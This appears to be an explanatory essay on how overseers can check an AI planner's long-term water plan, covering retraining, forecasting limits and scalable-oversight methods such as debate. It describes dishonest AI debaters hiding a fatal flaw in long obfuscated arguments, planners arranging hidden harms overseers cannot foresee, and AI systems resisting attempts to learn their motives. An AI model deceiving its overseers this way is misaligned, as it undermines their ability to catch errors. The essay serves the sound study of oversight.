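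The mentor could be a group of people with AI assistance, which would help wherever the assistance makes their answers safer. But the council is using an AI planner partly because it hopes for a better plan than its own engineers would write, and an agent that copies them gives up much of that advantage, though perhaps not all of it. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent eventually does as well as possible, even though its mentor doesn't, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses about the world, and the mentor must still be able to tell which actions are safe.

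### When retraining is enough

Such a mentor is unnecessary if every mistake is small. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little to people, and they care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The AI systems must also be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

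Under these conditions, developers don't have to anticipate dangerous cases. They can train the system on the decisions that actually come up. When circumstances change, the system makes mistakes for a while, and the developers retrain it on the new cases before the mistakes add up to much. Christiano's target for the total loss, compared with a system that always decides as it should, is of the order of

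ρk√T,

where T is the number of decisions and, as before, ρ stands for the stakes of a single decision and k for the delay before retraining. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. Learning theory guarantees such a bound for a simple class of problems. For neural networks, Christiano expects something similar but offers only an informal argument.

The benefit can take a long time to appear. In the earlier example of quarterly water prices, ρ was 100,000 euros and k was eight quarters. If the constant omitted from the formula is 1, the formula allows an average loss of about 73,000 euros a quarter over thirty years (120 quarters), which is not much better than losing the maximum of 100,000 every quarter.

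Christiano's argument also assumes that developers have a good measure of how well each decision turned out, and he warns that harm can still build up if they don't. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces. Even there, if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can gradually get worse without any single decision looking serious.

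Building permits below the dam could go wrong in this way. An AI system approves a few houses a year on the flood plain, and the council could refuse the next permit at any time. After thirty years the houses form a district, and the operators can no longer release a large flood without submerging it. Retraining would have prevented this only if the developers' measure of a good permit had included each house's small contribution to the problem. Small risks added up in the same way for the agent that failed after guessing wrong 450,000 times, at a risk of one in 40,000 each time.

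### Succeeding the first time and learning beforehand

Some decisions are high-stakes. People who debate alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, call this the problem of the first critical try. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) mostly uses the phrase for the first time that AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He points out that, in a broader sense, even a sip of bottled water is a critical try, because if the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker would not survive to learn from the mistake. People drink it anyway because poison is very unlikely. The lack of a second chance is therefore worrying only when there is also a real chance of failure.

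In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano says that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because researchers can build small models of alignment failures and learn from trial and error on weaker systems. He still expects difficulty, because companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it in time. As a result, he expects people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions.

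Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence, uses two space probes to show how earlier learning can be insufficient. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had learned a great deal from earlier probes and tests on Earth, but none of those had reproduced these exact conditions.

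The other probe, Viking 1, could receive new software by radio, so NASA could correct mistakes after launch. In 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA could never send it another one. As one reader objected, more care on Earth could probably have prevented this error, but that means the update had to be checked before it was sent as carefully as if the probe had never been able to receive updates.

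The example is relevant to plans that rely on correcting AI systems. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay published by the AI developer Anthropic, proposes making it a top priority to catch and fix a misaligned model after building or even deploying it. This could turn many critical errors into ordinary ones, but only while the means of correction still work. Christiano's low-stakes setting also requires this, since it rules out systems that can quickly corrupt their training.

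Readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued about whether Christiano had described Yudkowsky's view fairly. One thought the disagreement must be about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and that the essay contained no argument that could settle that question. Another replied that Yudkowsky had always asked whether people would learn enough beforehand, and had never claimed they would learn nothing.

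Both readers seem right, and Carlsmith also distinguishes learning something from learning enough. The moon landing succeeded the first time because engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. He thinks the main worry about AI is that safer conditions may not be similar enough, especially if the systems work against attempts to learn about their motives. Local generalisation has the same requirement in mathematical form, since reusing an old answer is safe only to the extent that the new situation is close to the old one.

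Silting at least involves no deception, and the council can treat reservoirs that have already filled with silt as earlier tries. How much it can learn from them depends on how similar their rivers are to this one, and the council can delay the decision while it finds out more.

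## Long-term strategy: how far ahead consequences can be predicted

How much the council would gain by waiting depends on what it could learn in the meantime. More surveys would improve its estimate of how fast the reservoir will silt up, but they won't show who will govern the region in 2050 or whether the city's biggest employer will have moved away by then. An overseer who checks a plan in advance will miss any consequence that is too far ahead for anyone to foresee, no matter how much AI help the overseer has.

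The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, use this limit to argue that an AI system with long-term goals of its own would not necessarily outcompete people with ordinary AI tools. Their reasons also bear on which plans an overseer can check.

### Work that people can judge on its own merits

Other people can directly evaluate what engineers, architects and software developers make, but according to Barak and Edelman, nobody can assess the strategy of a company's or country's leader with confidence until it has been carried out. This difference doesn't depend on how long the product has to last. A bridge must stand for decades, but engineers have standard ways of testing a design's strength before it is built. In the water plan, engineers can test the dam wall's design in the same way, but the decision to depend on a dam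 instead of using less water is a strategy.

One reader was surprised that engineers were placed on the short-term side, since a good software engineer designs a program with years of later changes in mind. The distinction seems to fit individual questions better than whole professions.

Barak and Edelman also claim that extra skill helps less as the horizon grows. Prediction errors increase the further ahead a forecaster looks, until they level off at the error of some simple rule, such as "expect the long-run average". Beyond that point, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a mediocre one who knows the rule. They cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above it, and mayors scored 0.6 above it. They argue that if quick information processing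 were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average.

This is weak evidence. Readers pointed out that if leadership also takes charm, luck or connections, choosing people for those qualities lowers leaders' average test score, even if more intelligence would help every one of them. We can also infer little about a system far outside the human range from differences between Swedish men.

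Their point about training is stronger. Suppose an AI system learns by trial and error, gets a reward only after completing 50 steps, and has a 10% chance of reaching a dead end at each step. Only about one attempt in 200 earns the reward (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005), so the system rarely has one to learn from. Unlike a chess program, a city can't return to an earlier state and try something else.

### An AI adviser and an AI chief executive

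Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

An AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how it would improve something that people can understand and measure. An AI chief executive instead chooses a whole strategy that has no short explanation and whose individual steps need not show any progress. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The full justification is the tree of all those moves and answers, which is far too big for a person to read. The company's owners would have to follow the strategy to the end on trust to get any benefit.

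Barak and Edelman doubt that company boards would accept this, or that the world is orderly enough for such strategies to work. They add that ideas can be hard to discover but easy to explain. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover. A council that insisted on plans it could understand might therefore lose little.

Another reader objected that a general tendency towards diminishing returns can't rule out an inscrutable strategy that works, because an AI system needs to find only one. The adviser's kind of plan also has the weakness of every early indicator, which can improve even when the plan later fails. For example, selling at a loss raises market share but can still ruin the company.

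### How fast errors grow

The weather shows why great skill can buy very little extra foresight. Suppose that any error in a forecast doubles every two days. Then

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/2).

If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size E, it stays useful for

2 × log₂(E / initial error) days.

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days. If the initial measurement is wrong by 0.1 degrees and the forecast becomes useless when it is wrong by 3.2 degrees, the error has to double five times, which takes ten days. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 20. Each extra day is harder to gain than the last, because the precision must be multiplied by the same factor again.

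The predictability limit is the horizon beyond which even the best forecaster does no better than the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. For daily weather, today's forecasters reach it after about ten days, when simulations become less accurate than the historical average for the place and season. A planner with instruments a thousand times better than the council's could predict a flood three weeks earlier, which would greatly help whoever runs the floodgates but make no difference to a thirty-year plan.

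Barak and Edelman believe that companies and countries are "chaotic" in roughly this way, though they say they don't mean the word in its full technical sense.

### Averages, slow processes and steering

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that they had misapplied chaos theory. She said its central result concerns systems that stay within fixed bounds. Such a system gradually loses all trace of where it started, until one can predict only how often it visits each state. She argued that wealth and technology are still far from any bounds that matter and have long grown along trends, so a planner with a better understanding of them could have a large long-term advantage.

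Barak answered that a distant outcome has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part, which is just noise in the long run. Kosoy was unconvinced. She wrote that fast and slow processes influence one another, so a planner can settle the slow ones first and work backwards to the details.

The water plan supports her on one point. Silt builds up over decades and depends on average rainfall, the slope of the valley and the soil, so forecasting it doesn't require predicting whether it will rain on a particular day in 2045, which nobody can do. Errors in the silt forecast don't double every two days. If a survey overstates the yearly silt by 20%, and the rate stays constant, the forecast is 20% too high after both one year and 25. Better measurement therefore improves the forecast by as much, in percentage terms, at a long horizon as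 at a short one.

By the end of the exchange, both agreed that some long-run trends are predictable, but they disagreed about whether a skilled planner can do much better than someone who just extends the trend. Forecasting records offer some evidence on this.

A different reply is that planners often don't need to predict. In a discussion of a related essay on chaos and superintelligence, one reader pointed out that an expert pinball player can't predict the ball's path but keeps it within reach of the flippers. Another suggested asking an AI system for plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. If the city reviewed its prices every five years and adjusted the gates every week, it wouldn't need to know the weather in 2045.

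But steering depends on feedback from outcomes, so it suits the gates much better than the choice of site. To choose the site, the council has to rely on whatever it can foresee about the valley.

### What nobody can foresee, the planner cannot intend

The limit on predictability applies to the planner as much as to the overseer. A planner can choose a plan for its effects in year 25 only if it knows what they will be. If nobody can know that, those effects, good or bad, could not have been among the planner's reasons. The plan may still fail, but only by accident, as it might have if the city's own engineers had drawn it up. The same limit restricts how precisely a planner could arrange a hidden harm for a distant date.

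This symmetry is complete only if the overseer can predict as far ahead as the planner. Otherwise there is an interval in which the planner foresees effects that the overseer does not. Where errors double every two days, a thousandfold advantage in precision makes that interval about 20 days long. For a reservoir filling with silt, it could last for decades, because a planner that had measured the riverbed properly would know roughly when the reservoir would fill, while a council with a poor survey would not. Overseers should therefore worry most about slow, regular processes that the planner understands better than they do. AI assistance can also help most in these cases, because the information the overseers lack can be found.

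A planner that stays in charge can also intend results whose details it can't predict, just as a chess player can set out to win without knowing which moves the opponent will make. If the planner runs the gates for thirty years, it can make corrections every week towards its goal, but if it only hands over the drawings, it has to put everything it intends into them.

Some harm is easy to foresee. A wall built with too little cement is more likely to fail, even if nobody can say in which year.

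### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Few people have recorded long-range forecasts in a form that can be scored. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser looked at past exercises that forecast ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, the information needed to check them was often hard to find, and the forecasters rarely quantified their confidence.

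The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected a small set of forecasts without these faults. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that borders would change or regions would break away. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

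The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

(f − x)²,

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For comparison, the researchers scored a rule that gave every country the base rate. That rule had an unfair advantage, because they set it to the rate at which such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in 1997.

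| Average Brier score | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons, 5 years** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Nuclear weapons, 10 years** | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| **Nuclear weapons, 25 years** | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **Borders, 5 years** | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Borders, 10 years** | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| **Borders, 25 years** | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse with distance partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes the question harder for everyone. Comparing the forecasters' error with that of the base-rate rule is therefore more informative. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error at 25 years was still half that of the rule. They assigned an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters. Both groups had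 about a third less error than the rule at five and ten years, but only about an eighth less at 25.

Forecasting skill can last 25 years on some subjects but has nearly gone by then on others. It can also run out much sooner. In Tetlock's earlier work, which looked at most five years ahead, specialists struggled to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. A 30-year plan will usually depend on several subjects with different limits, so the council would have to ask separately how far ahead each can be predicted.

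One specialist's reasoning from 1997 shows what such skill can consist of. The specialist wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb, but that powerful forces deterred most of them. In the specialist's view, sanctions would not hold back nationalist feeling in South Asia and North Korea, whereas Israel and the United States were watching the Middle East. Tetlock and colleagues think that specialists widely shared this view and outsiders did not. But an outsider could follow the reasoning in a minute, which is encouraging for an overseer whose advisers know more than it does.

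An AI assistant could also correct simple mistakes. If a country has a 10% chance of getting nuclear weapons in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula requires. The formula assumes a constant risk, which isn't always right, but the assistant could at least ask the forecaster about the difference.

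The study is weak evidence. There were few forecasters, they spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers chose slow-moving questions to give them a chance of predicting well. The scores also depend on the one course that history happened to take. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because it didn't happen. If it had, they would have scored 0.85 against the others' 0.73, where lower is better.

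### Experts against simple rules

A larger tournament also supports Barak. In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

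Part of the reason is that many questions concerned slow processes or unlikely events, for which simple rules work well. Superforecasters and experts were often wrong on the same questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

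The correlations between accuracy on these short-run questions and beliefs about risks over the rest of the century were all close to zero. A council therefore can't easily use advisers' records over two or three years to decide which of them to believe about 2050.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar difference between subjects in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that tried to predict several years of AI development. Its technical forecasts held up, including chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, but its forecasts about politics and culture mostly did not. Nardo thinks that people who predicted AI's capabilities well did so largely by taking steady trends seriously, and that this method often fails in politics. A water plan requires both technical and political forecasts, so an adviser who is excellent at predicting how pipes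 and silt will behave may have nothing useful to say about whether the next three governments will keep paying for the plan.

### Where AI forecasters stand

AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters, known as superforecasters, on ordinary questions. ForecastBench continually tests forecasts on economic data, conflicts, questions from prediction markets and similar material. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

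Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with people who were no longer competing. A live contest partly answers this. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

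This progress lets an overseer quickly get forecasts that once took a team of specialists weeks, but it doesn't show that AI systems can predict further ahead. A system appears in the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after its developers submit it, and no current AI system has existed long enough for anyone to score a 25-year forecast it made.

A plan also calls for conditional forecasts, which are more difficult. The council wants to know how much water the city will have in 2050 with the dam and without it. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, the experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

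A conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead planners about the effect of an action. Cities that build dams may tend to be already running short of water. "If the city builds a dam, it will have shortages" could then be a good forecast, even though the dam would reduce the shortages. To find the effect of the dam itself, a forecaster has to hold the other causes fixed. Alexander describes doing this by asking for a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

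The city will either build the dam or not, so nobody ever sees both results. The institute is working around this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. AI systems that do well in the game may not do well on real dams, but the game might show how much accuracy they lose in moving from ordinary questions to conditional and then causal ones.

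AI forecasters can share people's blind spots. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. An overseer who consulted a superforecaster and an AI system separately would have received underestimates from both.

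### Scoring forecasts that will not resolve in time

If the council pays advisers to forecast how long the reservoir will last, it can't wait decades to find out who deserved the money. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes several teams that each try to guess what the others will say. They can't agree on an answer beforehand, so each team looks for the answer the others are most likely to give. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, that answer is the most accurate forecast they can make.

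In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a method that scores forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts, using questions whose answers later became known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to conventional scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that people who have to predict each other still try to find the truth. It can't show that they would find it 25 years ahead, because nobody can yet check those answers.

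The method can also reward an error that everyone shares. Suppose the score is

−(r − m)²,

where r is a forecaster's answer and m is the median answer of the other team. Her best answer is then whatever she expects m to be. Imagine that an official survey gives the reservoir a life of 60 years, but she has seen measurements taken after a flood that suggest 25. If she thinks the other team relies on the survey, she should answer 60. In fact every member of both teams could have seen the flood measurements, and as long as each of them believed that the others had not, they would all answer 60 and all receive a perfect score.

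The forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad show how this could hide a more accurate forecast. Suppose one superforecaster had believed the chance was 20%. That forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.64, better than the 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3%. But if her reward had depended on matching the other superforecasters, she would have done best to say 2.3%, and the organisers would not have learned that she disagreed.

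The problem could be worse with AI forecasters. A thousand copies of one model would probably predict each other's answers very well, whatever mistakes they shared, and models trained on much the same text might not be much more independent. An overseer who saw them all agree on 60 years would learn little about the reservoir.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring alongside scores based on real outcomes, and also to judge explanations. Explanations could help the forecaster who has the flood measurements. If she can show the measurements to both teams before anyone answers, and the others find them convincing, she no longer has a reason to say 60.

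## Breaking a plan into claims that can be checked

The forecaster who had seen the flood measurements could correct the others only by showing them her evidence. The council can require its planner to show evidence too. It can ask which claims the water plan depends on and have other AI systems try to refute them one by one, instead of voting on whether the whole plan is good.

### Critique, recursive reward modelling and debate

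In critique, the simplest version, a second AI system lists flaws in the plan and a person checks the list. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes invent flaws. Larger models are better critics, but their own answers are also harder to criticise, so it isn't clear whether critique becomes more or less effective as models grow.

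Recursive reward modelling builds up the help in stages. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses "reward modelling" to mean training an agent with a model of human preferences. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the recursive version, in which already trained agents help to evaluate the next agent on a harder task. The council might start with an assistant that checks sediment calculations, use it to train another that checks reservoir designs, and use both to judge whole water plans.

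In debate, two AI systems argue against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller decides who said the most useful true things. The debaters don't list every beach and temperature, because each picks the line of argument it expects to win. The method relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

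In all three methods, someone splits the plan into claims, AI systems argue for or against them, and a person settles the smallest ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) points out that such methods need problems that can be split up this way, or answers that are easier to evaluate than to produce.

### Why a weak judge can check a strong planner

Computer scientists have studied a similar arrangement, the interactive proof, since the 1980s. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and any prover must have only a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

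The best-known result about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, is IP = PSPACE. It means that the problems with such proofs (IP) are exactly those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (PSPACE), even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. The verifier rewrites the statement as a claim about polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x + 1, and tests the prover's answers at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so if the verifier picks from a billion numbers, a false polynomial has at most a three-in-a-billion chance of passing a test. An overseer can therefore be far less capable than the planner and still almost never accept a false claim.

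But the rewriting requires the exact rules of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem fails if some steps depend on a black box, which gives answers without revealing its rules. Human judgement is a black box in this sense. For example, nobody can write a formula for what the council considers a fair water price.

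A competing AI system can make up for the missing formula. Suppose the planner simulates the reservoir for a million steps and a critic disputes the final state. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure in which the planner gives the simulated state at the halfway point and the critic picks which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after twenty rounds a person has only a single step to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general result of this kind: if people could in principle check a piece of reasoning by reading all of it, then with two competing AI systems they need to judge only a fixed number of steps, no matter how long the reasoning is.

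*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to look at. If a circuit of s logic gates can do the calculation being debated, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

This confirms only that the computer ran the simulation correctly. Halving the calculation doesn't help anyone check the separate claim that the valley will behave like the simulation.

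### Taking the water plan apart

Suppose the planner's main claim is that the dam will give the city enough water in 2050. Asked for its reasons, it produces a list that includes these:

| Claim | Kind | How a person can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A reservoir of 60 million cubic metres that gains 1 million of silt a year fills up in 60 years. | Arithmetic | Redo the division. |
| The wall in the drawings would hold back 60 million cubic metres. | Arithmetic | Recalculate the volume from the map. |
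| The river now carries 1 million cubic metres of silt a year. | Present fact | Inspect the survey or take new samples. |
| The rock under the wall is watertight. | Present fact | Drill and test it. |
| The city will have 900,000 inhabitants in 2050. | Statement about 2050 | Wait until 2050. |
| Future councils will keep the higher prices. | Statement about 2050 | Wait until 2050. |

The critic accepts the division but disputes the amount of silt. The planner cites the official survey. The critic replies that the surveyors took no samples during floods, when the river carries most of its silt, and that measurements after a flood suggest 2.4 million cubic metres a year. A councillor who knows no hydrology can compare the sampling dates with the flood records in a few minutes. If the higher figure is also correct, the reservoir will fill in 25 years instead of 60.

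The argument about population goes differently. The planner splits its figure into births, deaths and migration, and then splits migration into jobs and housing. It gives an 80% chance that the city's biggest employer will still be there in 2050, while the critic says 50%. Both can cite the company's lease and the history of similar companies, which a councillor can confirm, but the councillor can't confirm either probability. Splitting the claim further only produces more predictions. Irving and colleagues remark that a debate about whether a coin landed heads can't be useful if nobody ever reveals the coin.

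The councillor could still pick a winner, but only by choosing the forecast that sounded better, and training on those decisions would teach the debaters to sound better.

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate describes a way to test a probability. Suppose one debater claims there is a ¾ probability that a human rater would find a serious flaw in a certain study. If the other debater disputes this, the judge asks many raters and checks whether about three quarters of them find one. The council can't test the 80% this way because 2050 will happen only once.

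Breaking the plan into claims is still worthwhile because it shows how much the plan depends on statements of this kind. If ten of them must be true, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A planner that called each assumption "very likely" could easily make the council much more optimistic than that. The actual probability is harder to calculate because one recession could falsify several of the assumptions at once.

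Some claims about the present are hard to settle too. Bowkis and colleagues note that these methods assume one person can judge each small claim correctly, but that splitting a fuzzy task usually leaves some fuzzy pieces, such as whether the new prices are fair. They think splitting still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even when a person could settle each claim, there may be too many to check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The researchers changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evading questions or exploiting ambiguous words, but they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could find.

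They illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and argues that there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number.

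Barnes and Christiano also describe a method that a debater can use on ordinary questions. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

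Honest arguments can look much the same. The researchers wrote out two for comparison, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which the researchers considered unreasonable.

A planner could defend a bad dam site in this way with a geological argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The critic may have learned from hundreds of similar valleys that such walls leak, but be unable to identify the wrong step. If the city's engineers check 50 steps at random, they have a 5% chance of finding it. This can happen even if the planner is honest, because it may not have noticed its mistake.

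Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. Long experience can justify an expert's confidence even when the expert cannot write out reasons that a layperson could check.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution that doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. The planner (the prover) splits its claim into smaller ones, and the critic (the estimator) only estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and labels the estimator's probability as too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. The prover earns points if it was right about the direction of the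 error, according to the estimator's later answers or, in the last round, a person's judgement.

In the geological argument, the estimator could say that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and that each is equally likely to be it. Every step then has a 99.9% chance of being correct, but the conclusion is still false. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't point to a probability that is far off, so it receives almost no reward. The prover would also have to divide the argument into only a few parts at a time, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is about a billion when q is ten.

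The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the person's judgement in the last round must be right. The argument must also be stable. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ · ε.

Spare capacity makes a plan safer and also easier to check, because it lowers ρ and so makes the conclusion less sensitive to errors. If the city needs the dam, the wells and the water savings all to work, ρ is 3, because any one failure causes a shortage. If any two of the three are enough, a shortage requires at least two failures and ρ falls to 1.5.

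The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Its guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its current authors found and corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages. In its protocol, the critic wins immediately if it can show that the planner's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose the planner says that most of 99 published papers support a method, and counts 66 in favour. If most of the 99 don't support it, the planner must have miscounted at least 17 of the 66, so a random pick from the 66 has at least a one in four chance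 of finding an error. But if the planner counts only 50 in favour, one miscounted paper would overturn the majority, and the critic can reject the argument as too sensitive.

An argument with five such levels, each with 66 of 99 claims in favour, has about 9.5 billion smallest claims. The critic still has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4^5) chance of exposing a lie in each debate, so about 5,000 debates would expose it with 99% probability. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

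Breaking a plan into claims doesn't supply an answer that doesn't exist yet. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the prover-estimator game requires someone to observe a state that is otherwise unobserved. Nobody can observe the population in 2050 yet, so the best available substitute is a person's opinion, and the debaters would learn to predict that opinion.

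### Goals and the steps towards them

A plan can also be too long for anyone to judge in one piece. Yan and Lipton's *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* considers an overseer who gives reliable feedback only on work below a certain length. If a plan has 30 goals with 30 steps each, the overseer can judge the list of goals, or the steps towards one goal, without judging all 900 steps together. One part of the AI system learns to choose goals and the other parts learn to reach them.

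If the overseer can give numerical scores, it only needs to score the steps, and the losses from imperfect parts add up instead of multiplying. This requires that each part lose many points if it ends anywhere except at its goal, however good its steps looked, because the next part is meant to start from that goal. A crew that lays a pipe quickly and cheaply but doesn't connect it should score badly.

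Comparisons contain less information than scores. The council may know which of two dam designs is better, and which of two water-saving campaigns, and still not know whether to build a dam or save water. It may therefore have to compare goals as well. Assuming that the system will reach each goal perfectly makes this easier but biases the comparison. Halving the part of the error that depends on step comparisons then takes 16 times as many of those comparisons, but only four times as many if the council takes the system's actual performance into account.

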